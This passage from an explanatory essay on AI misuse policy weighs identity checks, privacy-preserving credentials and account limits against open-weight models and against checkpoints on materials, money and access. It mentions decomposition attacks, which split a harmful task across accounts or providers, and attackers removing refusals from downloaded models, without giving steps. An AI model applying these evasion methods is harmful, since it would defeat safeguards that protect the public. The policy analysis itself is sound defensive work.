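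Identity checks can also deter people who qualify for access. Someone seeking advice about an abusive partner, or a journalist investigating a government, may not want to show an AI company their passport. Requiring identification only for the most sensitive capabilities would keep most conversations pseudonymous, but unverified accounts could still get answers to most pieces of a decomposition attack.

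Privacy-preserving credentials, another item on Sun and colleagues' list, could reduce this conflict. A trusted organisation would check a person's identity once and issue a digital credential. The credential would produce the same pseudonym whenever the person joined a particular service, so the provider could limit each person to one account without learning their name. If each provider received a different pseudonym, providers couldn't link the person's activity across services. This would protect privacy but make an attack spread across providers harder to detect. People could still lend or sell their credentials.

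### Models without accounts

A provider's identity checks don't apply to an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded. The attacker can remove the model's refusals, ask for the whole task at once and leave no record with any AI company. Account controls therefore help only for tasks where a provider's model still offers something the open model doesn't.

Account controls are still useful while the best hosted models remain ahead of open ones, because they can keep some attackers from getting the hardest pieces of a decomposed task. But as open models improve, checks on materials, money and access to computer systems become more important, because they apply whichever model the attacker used. A DNA supplier can refuse an order, a bank can hold a transfer, and an employer can meet a job applicant in person. Some harms have no such checkpoint. For example, publishing convincing false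 articles requires little more than the text and a website.
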